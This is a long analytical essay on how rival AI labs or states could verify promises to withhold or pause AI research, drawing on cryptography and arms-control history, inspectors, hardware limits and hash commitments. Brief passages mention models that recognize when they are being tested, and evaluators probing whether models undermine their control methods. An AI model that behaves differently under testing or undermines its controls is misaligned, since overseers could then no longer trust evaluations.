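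In 1990 the cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis, a technique for attacking ciphers. They found that DES, a cipher designed at IBM, resisted it surprisingly well, and that even small changes to its tables could make DES much weaker, which was hard to explain as luck. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, a member of IBM's design team, confirmed that the team had known about the technique in 1974 and had kept it secret after discussions with the NSA.

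The design of DES was public from 1975, but cryptographers couldn't recognize its unusual strength until they had discovered the technique themselves. Birch might have the same difficulty with Alder's model if Birch didn't know which ability to test. In 1993 Mitsuru Matsui of Mitsubishi Electric published a different technique, and DES showed no special resistance to it, which suggests that the cipher's designers hadn't known about it.

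The Flame malware exposed an unpublished method more quickly. Security researchers announced its discovery in May 2012, after it had been spying on computers in Iran and elsewhere in the Middle East for at least two years. It passed itself off as a genuine Microsoft update, using a digital certificate its makers had forged. Academics had already shown that such forgeries were possible, but Marc Stevens, a cryptographer in Amsterdam, examined the certificate and found that the forgers had used an unpublished variant of the attack. This was strong evidence of withheld research, because the forgery unambiguously worked and Stevens could analyze how its makers had produced it.

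Stevens's analysis did not show who had done the research. The Washington Post, citing unnamed Western officials, reported that the United States and Israel had developed Flame. Researchers could not have learned anything from the certificate if the malware had remained hidden.

Researchers at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, kept a more important discovery secret for longer. In 1970 James Ellis worked out that two people could communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. Clifford Cocks found a practical way to do it in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in 1974. American academics independently discovered similar methods and published them in 1976 and 1977. These methods later became essential to secure communication on the internet. The public learned of the British work only in December 1997.

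GCHQ made little use of the discovery at first, partly because computers were too slow, so there was no product that could show outsiders an unexplained ability. Once the academics had published, a British product that used the method would have looked ordinary. A capability jump can reveal a withheld discovery only if somebody uses the discovery where outsiders can see the results, and only until others can do the same thing.

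These three cases cannot show how often such secrets come to light, because historians know only about the ones that did. They do suggest that secrets can stay hidden for a long time. Outsiders took about 16 years to discover the technique behind the strength of DES, and they did not hear about Cocks's method for 24 years.

### Connecting a jump to a broken promise

AI labs put their discoveries into products much sooner than GCHQ did, but they still keep their best models to themselves for a while. In November 2026 Anthropic's strongest internal model scored 186.3 on the company's version of the ECI, while its best released model scored 179.4. At the 29 points a year that dprkay took from METR's graph, the internal model was about 12 weeks ahead. Without the published scores, Birch would not have known about that lead. An official tester with access to unreleased models might see such a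 jump sooner. If Alder trained a model only for its government's use, Birch might never see the jump.

Even a lab that plans to release its model must first train, finish and test it. Large training runs alone usually take three or four months, according to gw. If OpenAI's jump came from two years of accumulated research, some of its methods were already two years old when outsiders could first notice their effects. Birch might therefore discover a secret project only after Alder had benefited from it for years.

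Alder could also disguise a jump. If it discovered a 10-fold gain, it could spread the improvement over five releases, so that each appeared to add only about an extra 1.6-fold. It could also publicly lease more chips than it needed, so that Birch would attribute the improvement to computing power. Both tricks would cost Alder money, and holding back its best model might also lose it customers, so a jump is harder to hide than a missing paper.

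Suppose Birch nevertheless becomes sure that Alder has an unpublished method. If Alder promised to share its results, Birch has good evidence of a breach, though Alder might reply that it needed time to write up the work. If Alder promised only not to publish dangerous results, it has kept its promise.

If Alder promised to stop the research, Birch also has to know when Alder found the method and where it came from. Suppose Alder made the promise on January 1, 2026, and released a much better model that March. It might have done all the research in 2024 and 2025, as OpenAI apparently did for Spud. Or it might have hired someone who already knew the method, or copied a rival's model by distillation. Birch can measure how good the new model is, but can't tell from the test scores when the method was discovered.

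## Informants, inspectors and hardware

Some of Alder's employees know when the company discovered the method behind its new model. To get direct evidence, Birch needs an informant, permission to send in inspectors, or a way to examine the chips Alder runs its experiments on. Such evidence could settle questions that missing papers and capability jumps leave open. But informants may never come forward, and Alder can refuse inspections.

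### Twenty-eight ways to check

Scher asked how governments could verify a ban on research that advances the most capable AI systems, and chose 28 mechanisms from a longer list. The 28 fall into four groups.

| Purpose | Mechanisms | Examples | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence gathering, interviews, search warrants | Somebody has to talk, or the project has to leave traces |
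| Monitoring declared organizations | 12 | Resident auditors, automated code review, registration of research plans, model testing | They reach only organizations that inspectors know about |
| Checking the work of declared chips | 5 | Review of training code, monitoring of what AI models do | They miss undeclared chips |
| Keeping dangerous knowledge from spreading | 3 | Better security for research methods and models | They prevent violations but don't detect them |

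Scher judged that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably work best against secret projects. For declared organizations, Scher preferred automated checks of their code and of the work their AI models do. These judgments are informal and based on experience in other fields, because no government has tried the methods on a secret AI project. Scher called secret data centers the hardest problem and was uncertain how easily countries could verify a ban.

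A ban might also leave less research to detect. Scher guessed that criminalizing frontier research would reduce the effort spent on it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but called the figure speculative. But a criminal law would do little to stop a project run by the government that is supposed to enforce it.

### What informants can add

An informant can explain what a project is for and when it began, which outsiders can rarely work out from papers or products. Scher suggested anonymous reporting channels, rewards, and asylum for informants and their families. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, offers a model for the rewards. It gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But those whistleblowers report to an American agency, whereas a researcher who exposes a state project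 to a foreign rival may be committing treason, so asylum could matter more than the money.

Larger projects are also more likely to have an informant. Suppose each member has a 0.2% chance of informing Birch in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one member informs is 33% with 200 members, but only 2% with 10. In the earlier example of two labs, with no false alarms, the larger project's detection rate would deter a temptation of up to 3, while the smaller project's would deter only up to 0.18, or about two months' worth of compliance.

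Informants can also be mistaken, and rewards may attract people who make up reports. During the Second World War, two German intelligence officers collected reports from Soviet prisoners about germ warfare research. Zilinskas (2016) writes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that some of this information was wrong but much of it was worthwhile. Birch would want to check an informant's report against other intelligence, such as intercepted messages or financial records of chip rentals and hiring. Arms control treaties from SALT I to New START allowed each side to use its own surveillance technology and forbade the other to interfere with it.

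An informant's report could also lead to an inspection. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member country demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which has no right to refuse. Scher noted that no country had yet used this power, so a right to inspect doesn't guarantee a high detection rate.

### The Soviet biological weapons program

The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention banned the development and production of germ weapons but included no system of inspection. At about the same time, the Soviet Union began a program to make more effective weapons through genetic engineering. Zilinskas, who interviewed former members of the program, called it by far the largest in the world.

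Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts five military sites and nearly 50 other institutes and factories in the Soviet bioweapons program. Many belonged to Biopreparat, which claimed to be a civilian pharmaceutical organization and employed at least 30,000 people. The program violated the Biological Weapons Convention for nearly two decades.

Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons program. In 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, where the army had a biological weapons laboratory, and Soviet officials denied that it was responsible. Western governments learned how large the program was only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in October 1989. According to the Federation of American Scientists, he revealed that the program was ten times larger than American or British intelligence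 had estimated. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, defected to the United States in 1992 and supplied more details.

Pasechnik's evidence did not immediately end the violation. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (National Security Archive, 2010) describes internal documents showing that Soviet leaders decided to keep concealing the program. Reciprocity requires governments to act on what they discover, but the American and British governments protested privately, partly because they did not want to weaken Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader. President Boris Yeltsin ordered the program to stop only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved.

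The case also suggests how rarely informants may come forward. The Federation of American Scientists counted between 1,000 and 2,000 experts on deadly pathogens at Biopreparat. Pasechnik defected 15 years after Biopreparat's founding, or one defection per 15,000 to 30,000 years of expert work. At that rate, a secret project with 200 experts would produce a defector about once in 75 to 150 years. This estimate is very rough because it rests on one defection and the workforce changed over time. The rate would probably be higher in a country whose citizens can travel freely, but a rival may worry most about projects in countries that restrict travel.

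Even a senior defector may know only part of a secret program. Zilinskas found that Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know about decisions at the highest level. They could describe the research but had little direct knowledge of why the leadership had ordered it or how it planned to use the weapons. Similarly, a member of Alder's training team might describe a forbidden method without knowing whether the company's directors had approved it.

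The United States had trouble convincing the Soviet Union, which was hiding its own program, that the American one had ended. President Richard Nixon stopped the American program in 1969, and journalists watched the weapons being destroyed. In August 1972 Boris Petrovsky, the Soviet health minister, led a visit to former weapons laboratories that were becoming cancer research centers. He complained that the visit was superficial, and his party seemed unimpressed. A tour of one closed site could not rule out a secret program somewhere else.

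American intelligence may have made this problem worse. Zilinskas and his co-author Milton Leitenberg argued that it had spread false stories suggesting that the United States was still making such weapons (*Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare*, Bangor Daily News, 2012). They thought the Soviet Union had apparently increased its anthrax production because it believed the Americans were doing the same. The link to the false stories is uncertain, since none of the available documents from the Soviet leadership mention them. If the link is real, the United States kept its promise but helped convince the Soviet Union that it had not.

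### Leaks about unreleased AI models

AI companies' employees have been much more willing to talk. Outsiders learned of Google DeepMind's publication embargo from its researchers, and in November 2026 insiders described a dispute over models that Anthropic and OpenAI had not released. Mills (2026), in *AI employees sound alarm*, cited more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said the unreleased models were far more powerful than the public ones and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some people wanted to keep future models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

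The public already knew that such models existed, because an Anthropic mathematician had used one to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The sources described what employees believed and feared, which outsiders could not have learned from the proof. But Mills does not describe any withheld research method in the article or say when anyone discovered one. The two dozen sources also described the same debates, so their accounts amount to fewer than two dozen independent pieces of evidence.

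Anthropic told Mills that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the pretraining of a recent model to improve security. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Outsiders had no direct way to check either statement. A rival could learn from the article that the labs were withholding models, but would need other evidence to find out whether they were also slowing their research.

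The encouraging contrast with Biopreparat may not apply to a secret government project. An employee who tells an American journalist about a safety dispute risks less than one who gives a foreign government evidence of secret research. People may also be more willing to expose something they consider dangerous than to report that their employer has not shared a useful discovery.

### Inspectors in a known laboratory

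If Alder has declared its research, Birch doesn't have to wait for an informant. Scher proposed placing full-time auditors inside such organizations. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor at Alder could follow projects week to week and question the researchers, but would have to understand their experiments well enough to recognize forbidden work.

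Alder could also register its research plans before starting. Scher thought this would mainly prevent accidental violations, although officials might misjudge a plan because nobody can fully predict where research will lead. Also, if inspectors found a substantial experiment that Alder had never registered, it would be harder for Alder to call it a misunderstanding. In the earlier model, registration may help more by lowering the false alarm rate than by raising the detection rate.

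Inspectors could also test Alder's models for unexplained gains. Without a ban, Birch has to separate the effect of a secret method from that of ordinary progress, which it can estimate only roughly. Under an agreement that restricted both research and computing power, models should hardly improve, so any clear gain would be suspicious. Inspectors would still need access to the models. Scher also warned that researchers can't reliably predict capabilities from computing power and methods, and that some models recognize when someone is testing them. A surprising score would therefore justify further investigation but would not prove a violation.

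Some measures are easier to introduce but provide weaker evidence. Alder could keep records for inspectors to request, or have at least five employees from different divisions sign a statement that no forbidden research was under way. Scher expected such statements to be easy to obtain but ineffective against a highly competent violator.

### The price of letting inspectors in

An inspector who learns enough to clear Alder may also learn how to copy its work. Coe and Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019) models this problem with two states, one that might secretly build weapons and another that wants to make sure it doesn't.

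In the model, a state that cheats has a chance λ of succeeding each period. If it fails, the other state has a chance τ of detecting the attempt. Let k be the cost of trying, and G the amount by which success would leave the cheater better off than punishment would. S is the total gain to both states from having a deal, and d is the discount factor. A deal can deter cheating if

d × [λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ dλG − k.

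The left side is what the cheater can expect to lose if its attempt becomes known, and the right side is what it can expect to gain. Suppose a secret AI project has a 10% chance of succeeding each year and costs 0.1, with G = 4, S = 1 and d = 0.9. The chance of detection must then be at least 21%. If spies and satellites would detect only 5% of such projects, the deal also needs inspectors.

But suppose that what the inspectors learned would be worth 1.5 to the monitoring state if it went back to racing. Even if that state received the whole gain of 1 from the deal, it would gain more by leaving and using the information. The other state can foresee this and refuse inspections. No deal is then possible, even though both states would prefer one to a race.

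The actual detection requirement could be higher than 21%, because that figure is based on the assumptions that success becomes public immediately and that monitoring never produces a false alarm. A secret training method could work without outsiders noticing, and AI indicators often have innocent explanations.

Coe and Vaynman found the same trade-off in several historical cases. After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was hiding weapons. Other governments remained suspicious, which contributed to the 2003 war. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. Countries had more success limiting construction of large warships, which spies could count without shipyard inspections.

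AI research probably makes the trade-off worse. An inspector can count missiles without learning how to build one, but someone has to examine a training method to decide whether it breaks an agreement. Scher suggested that an AI system could review a lab's code and report to the inspectors only whether it had found forbidden research. Both sides would then have to be sure that the system was competent, that nobody had tampered with it and that it had seen all the code it was supposed to.

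### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In 2026 two frontier labs began letting outside evaluators work inside them. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a September essay in which Anthropic's Dario Amodei called such access the key step in verifying any promise to slow AI development and compared it to supervision inside banks. Later that month Anthropic announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture. It acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to pay them.

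*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that in October Anthropic gave six people from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require some redactions. *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some information might help malicious users and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this information and tell the public what they concluded from it.

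METR's study of whether Anthropic was speeding up is an early example of what such access can achieve. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also saw internal data on training, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models.

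For that study, Anthropic had the right to redact any information that was not already public. METR had the right to say when information had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. Readers learned from these disclosures that most of the key evidence was missing. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information.

METR also disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but says the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Gyges had argued in September that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic to be a real check on the company, and noted that some of METR's staff had strong social ties to employees of AI companies. This disagreement counts somewhat against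 that criticism, but it doesn't answer another of Gyges's objections, that Anthropic can withdraw METR's authority whenever it likes.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Each works within an agreed scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the methods that control them. Apollo can explain publicly what limits OpenAI placed on its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its staff will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for behavior such as deception.

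OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-level access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the program did not fulfill Altman's promise.

A foreign rival would have further reasons for doubt. The companies chose the evaluators, and the rival's own experts can't examine the redacted evidence. Most of the assessments test whether AI models are safe, rather than whether the company has withheld a discovery or continued research it promised to stop. An evaluator could judge a model's safety correctly without noticing a broken research promise.

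Suppose Birch puts the chance that Alder is breaking such a promise at 20%. An honest lab would get a favorable report 95% of the time, and a dishonest one 60% of the time because the violation lies outside the evaluators' scope. A favorable report would lower Birch's estimate only to 14%. If the evaluators looked specifically for forbidden research and a dishonest lab got a favorable report only 10% of the time, the estimate would fall to 2.6%. Birch would also have to trust the evaluators, and their report still wouldn't cover a government project outside the company.

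### What hardware can reveal

Computer chips can provide evidence even if nobody talks, but eight H100s would have been enough for about half of the 36 innovations that Barnett studied. The Transformer's inventors trained their models on eight older chips that together had less than a tenth of the speed of one H100. Nine of the innovations needed hardly any calculation to test, because the new method gave mathematically identical results more efficiently. Some of these still needed many chips at once. ZeRO, which spreads the training of a large model across many chips, used the equivalent of about 50 H100s.

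The next table assumes the chips run at 40% of their maximum speed. The first row uses the limit on total operations that would have allowed about half of the innovations. The second row uses Barnett's projection for 2028, which leaves out innovations that need very little computation.

| Work | Operations | Time on 8 H100s | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments behind an innovation at the limit | 10^21 | 4 days | 42 minutes |
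| Experiments behind a typical innovation in 2028, if the trend continues | 10^24 | 10 years | 1 month |
| A large training run | 10^26 | 990 years | 8 years |

A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as a few electric ovens. To finish the large training run in three months, a lab would need about 32,000 H100s, and their servers would draw about 40 megawatts. Outsiders have a good chance of noticing a building that uses that much electricity, whereas a lab could run the experiments in the first row in an ordinary office.

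Barnett's figures are only a rough guide to what researchers would need under a ban. The innovations all concern pretraining and come from models whose developers described their methods openly. Secret methods at other labs may need more computing power. But researchers with few chips would have reason to choose smaller experiments and to abandon unpromising ones sooner. Barnett concluded that limits on computing power alone were unlikely to slow improvements in methods dramatically.

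Even if inspectors can't find a small experiment, they may be able to detect the use of its results. A secret team that discovers a better training method will eventually want to use it in a large model. If all the largest data centers are under inspection, reviewers can check whether the training code there contains a method that was unknown when the agreement began. This would help determine whether Alder already had the method when it made its promise, which test scores can't show. Scher considered this review especially valuable. It would not catch a method that Alder used only on undeclared chips.

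Automation makes chips more important as evidence. At present, a secret project needs both experts and computing power. If AI systems do nearly all the research, a project that once employed 200 people might need only 10, and the chance that somebody would inform Birch in the earlier example would fall from 33% to 2%. AI systems have no families to take abroad and no former colleagues to notice their absence, but they still need chips.

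Inspectors could monitor AI models running on declared chips to see whether they are planning or writing code for forbidden experiments. Scher noted that intensive monitoring of AI systems would raise fewer legal and moral objections than similar monitoring of people. But a model needs far fewer chips to do research than a lab needed to train it, so Scher concluded that inspectors could be highly confident only if they monitored nearly every relevant cluster of chips.

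## Proving that one has held something back

So far Birch has done all the searching, on the assumption that Alder has something to hide. But a lab that is withholding research wants its rivals to know. If Alder has withheld its method for training hackers for two years, Birch will withhold its own research in return only if it believes that Alder had something to publish. Alder has to prove this without revealing the method.

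### Sealed envelopes

Scientists face a similar problem when they want credit for a discovery they aren't ready to publish. Since the eighteenth century, the French Academy of Sciences has let them deposit a description in a sealed envelope. The Academy records the date and keeps the envelope closed until the depositor asks to open it. In November 1772 Antoine Lavoisier deposited a note in which he reported that sulfur and phosphorus gain weight when they burn. The Academy opened it the following May, after he had done more experiments.

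Frédéric Joliot's group, which had refused to hold back its uranium results in April 1939, used the same procedure once France was at war. On October 30 Joliot, Halban and Kowarski deposited a paper on the possibility of an unlimited chain reaction in uranium, and the Academy opened it only after the war. Sealing the paper protected their claim to the idea without revealing it to the Germans. Halban and Kowarski also left sealed papers in England, where they worked from 1940. According to the French news site Enerzine, James Chadwick, who had discovered the neutron, sent two of their envelopes to the Royal Society because he feared the contents were too sensitive to publish.

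An author gets no credit for the contents of a sealed envelope while it stays closed. In February 1940 Wolfgang Doeblin, a mathematician serving in the French army, sent the Academy a paper on random processes. He died that June. When the Academy finally opened the envelope in 2000, mathematicians learned that he had anticipated important results that others found after the war. The system also requires trust in whoever keeps the envelopes. A foreign government might suspect that the keeper had read the paper or changed the date.

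### A commitment that needs no keeper

A cryptographic commitment does the same job without a trusted keeper. It uses a hash function, a procedure that turns a file of any length into a short code called a hash. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one comma in the file produces a completely different hash. Nobody has published a practical way to recover a file from its hash, or to find two files with the same hash.

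Alder would proceed as follows:

1. It writes down the method and saves the final version of the document, m.
2. It generates a random string, r, of 256 bits.
3. It puts the string in front of the document and computes the hash, c = SHA-256(r followed by m).
4. It publishes c where it cannot later alter the date, for example in a newspaper, or sends it to Birch.
5. It keeps r and m secret and unchanged.
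6. When the danger has passed, it publishes both. Anyone can repeat the calculation and check that the result is c.

The random string protects documents that a rival could guess. Without it, if Birch knew the document was one of a million likely sentences, it could hash them all in about a second and look for a match. Because the string comes before the document, Birch would also have to guess the string, which has 2^256 possible values.

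The commitment must also prevent Alder from changing its story. In 1610 Galileo announced a discovery about Saturn as a jumble of letters, so that he could unscramble them later and prove he had been first. But Johannes Kepler rearranged the letters into a message about two moons of Mars. Weak hash functions have the same fault, because one hash can match several documents. In 2007 Marc Stevens and two colleagues published the hash of a document that supposedly predicted the winner of the 2008 US presidential election. They had prepared twelve documents with the same hash, each naming a different winner, to show that people should stop using MD5, an old hash function.

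A commitment may have to last for decades, so Alder should consider whether somebody will break SHA-256 too. The weaknesses Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December 2026 did not affect the newer American standards, which is somewhat reassuring because one of those standards relies on hash functions such as SHA-256. Alder could also publish hashes from two different functions, so that a forger would have to defeat both at once.

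Even a perfect commitment proves only a few things.

| What Alder might want to prove | Does the opened commitment prove it? |
|---|---|
| It had the document by the date it published the hash | Yes, though the document may be much older |
| It has not changed the document since | Yes, if the hash function is sound |
| The method works | No, but others can now test it |
| It held nothing else back | No |
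| It did not use the method itself | No |
| It did not share the method privately | No |
| It held the method back because it was dangerous | No |

Alder could also cheat by publishing, say, ten hashes in January, each for a different speculative method, and then opening only the document that most resembles whatever discovery Birch later announces. Birch can guard against this by insisting that Alder open every commitment by an agreed date. Alder could also keep a research log in which each entry's hash covers the previous entry's hash. An inspector could then check that nobody had deleted or altered an entry, because any such change would alter every later hash. But researchers could still leave a secret project out of the log.

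A lab with no discovery can publish the hash of a blank page, so Birch learns almost nothing from Alder's commitment until Alder opens it. Gregory Breit's dated manuscripts worked better in 1940 partly because his committee had read them. Alder could similarly open its commitment privately to an evaluator both labs trust.

The meaning of an opened commitment also depends on the promise. If Alder promised to hold back dangerous results, the opened commitment proves that Alder had one and did not publish it. But if Alder promised to share its results, opening the commitment amounts to admitting that it had a result by a certain date and did not share it.

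Commitments may be most useful when labs promise to stop a line of research. On the day the agreement begins, each lab could commit to everything it already knows on the subject. If Birch later noticed an unexplained jump in the performance of Alder's models and accused Alder of continuing the research, Alder could reveal the relevant document to show that it had the method before the promise. Test scores can't show this. The documents would have to be specific, or Alder could commit to a long list of vague ideas and claim that any later discovery was among them.

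### Proving that a method works

For some discoveries, Alder can prove more without opening anything. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that researchers had found using the Claude Mythos Preview model. One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, and the other improved on earlier attacks on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. According to the blog post *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), outsiders can easily check a complete attack like the one on HAWK, which broke a weaker version of HAWK in a few hours, by running the code and seeing whether it recovers the keys. A modest speed-up like the one on AES is harder to check. A computer can verify a formal proof of it, but experts still have to confirm that the proof is of the right statement.

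A lab with a complete attack could prove that it works without handing over the code. Birch could create 20 new keys and challenge Alder to break them. If Alder succeeded, Birch would know that the attack worked and which system was vulnerable, but not how the attack was done.

A training method is much harder to demonstrate this way. The discovery is about how much computing power training takes, and if Alder showed Birch a model trained with the method, Birch couldn't tell how much Alder had used.

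### Announcing that one is withholding

A lab can also announce that it is withholding something. When OpenAI did so with GPT-2 in February 2019, some researchers accused it of exaggerating the danger to get attention. The announcement also revealed what was worth copying, including the model's size and the kind of web pages used to train it. In August two recent graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released their own version, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing. OpenAI released its largest version in November, saying that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Outsiders could then judge the danger for themselves, nine months after the announcement.

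Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 was easier to check. The company restricted Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking ability but gave it to selected organizations so that they could secure their software, and these organizations could test the claim from the start. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, though it was unclear how much the model helped find them. So the claim was more than marketing, even if Anthropic also benefited from the publicity.

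A company may say much the same things about a model whether it fears the model or is proud of it. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI and Anthropic both hoped to sell shares to the public soon. They were trying to convince investors that their businesses were growing fast and governments that their models were safe. OpenAI had just said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cybersecurity risk, and that only trusted testers would initially get its strongest cybersecurity abilities. This might reassure a nervous regulator, but an investor might conclude from it that OpenAI had built something extraordinary.

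Outsiders may also struggle to tell why a company is holding something back, even when the company openly says it has it. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased system that it called Model 2. The system scored 62.8% on a test of whether it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, listed several plausible reasons for not releasing Model 2, only some of which would be restraint. Anthropic might have specialized it for internal work, thought it too dangerous, or worried that it would speed up other developers.

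### The cryptography statement of December 2026

The most consequential announcement of this kind came jointly from two rival labs. On December 2 three US federal bodies, including the NSA, said that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but that they saw no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the NSA issued its own notice calling the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

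Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed that their researchers had made the discoveries while testing unreleased models. The companies had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. They did not mention the NSA's reported request to pause their research.

The companies named no vulnerable algorithm, but they still narrowed a rival's search. Anthropic publicly stated that the weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, rather than in badly written software, and that the newer standards don't share them. Those standards are meant to replace systems based on factoring large numbers and on elliptic curves, so a rival would probably check those older systems first. It would also know that AI models can help find the weaknesses, and that two labs had succeeded separately.

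The statement revealed these clues, but it also gave organizations a reason to replace vulnerable systems sooner. It left out information that some of them wanted, such as whether elliptic curves, which Bitcoin depends on, were affected. According to The Rupture Brief, Bitcoin's price briefly rose by about 3% and lost the gain by mid-afternoon.

There are good reasons to believe the labs had found something serious. They compete with each other, and the government supported their account. They also said they would move their own systems to the newer standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. That would be an expensive way to get publicity, though the government was urging everyone to move anyway.

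Anthropic's earlier conduct supports its stated motive. In July it published the attacks on HAWK and AES, which affected no system in use, and in December it withheld weaknesses that did. A company that kept discoveries secret for commercial advantage would have had less reason to base that choice on whether a discovery affected systems in use.

A foreign government might see the matter differently, because the NSA breaks into foreign communications as well as protecting American ones, and it has known about these weaknesses since the labs reported them. The labs could keep every promise not to publish while the NSA used the weaknesses against China. The statement doesn't include a hash of the labs' findings. If it had, the labs could have revealed the findings once the world had changed its systems, and outsiders could then have confirmed what the labs knew by December 5, but not when they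 had made the discoveries or who had used them in the meantime.

The labs defended their research by citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had argued that week that slowing legitimate research won't prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Her argument is stronger against a pause in research than against withholding the methods. If two American labs found the weaknesses separately, a foreign one will probably find them too, so secrecy may delay rivals by only a few months. But that delay would be valuable if people used it to replace vulnerable systems. A pause would leave defenders knowing less, and foreign rivals couldn't see whether the labs were observing it, so they would be unlikely to show restraint in return.

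### OpenAI and Anthropic exchange their loss figures

In November and December 2026, the same two companies disclosed information that rivals could match with similar disclosures. On November 22, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested that labs adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, with each lab promising not to cross a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models' behavior. He acknowledged that the figures would help competitors see where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures was more urgent.

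OpenAI gave away a good deal. It revealed that an unreleased model had reached a loss of 0.732, lower than GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) notes that a model at about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and that OpenAI said it expected further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. Competitors could now work out, and plan for, how soon OpenAI would get there: at the rate METR had calculated for the months since February, it would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in less than three months.

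Some observers immediately asked why Anthropic had not done the same. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had. On November 30 Mowshowitz called on Anthropic to publish its own figures or explain why loss was a poor measure, and on December 4 Anthropic did both.

Kaplan wrote that he was "responding in kind" and released loss figures going back to the first Claude model, including those for three unreleased models from August, September and November. 机器之心 reports that their losses were 0.238, 0.231 and 0.225, while Anthropic's best released model had 0.237. OpenAI could see that Anthropic had almost matched its best released model internally by August and had since surpassed it. Anthropic also published capability scores for the three models, which OpenAI had not done for its own unreleased model.

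### What the companies could check

Neither company could check much of what the other had published. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, because each company measured loss on its own text.

The numbers would be hard to compare even on the same text, because labs usually report the average loss per token, and different models divide text into these pieces differently. Suppose Alder's model divides a document into 250,000 tokens with an average loss of 0.8, and Birch's divides it into 200,000 tokens with an average loss of 1.0. The total loss is 200,000 for both, so the models predict the document equally well, although Alder's figure looks 20% better. The labs could fix this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters in the document, but they would still need to agree on a document that neither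 had used in training.

Anthropic could at least test OpenAI's public models. It gave GPT-6.2 Astra a capability score of 176.4, though it tested OpenAI's models in their public settings and its own models in their best internal settings. Neither company could test the other's unreleased models, so each had to trust the other's most sensitive figures. Lying about these figures would have gained either company little in 2026, because no limit yet depended on them. Once one did, a lab close to the limit would have a reason to overstate its loss.

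### Anthropic's objections to a limit on loss

Kaplan thought loss was useful for research and as an early warning, but raised three objections to basing a limit on it.

First, loss leaves out the gains from reinforcement learning. A ban on models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 (0.876) but allowed the more capable o3 (0.902).

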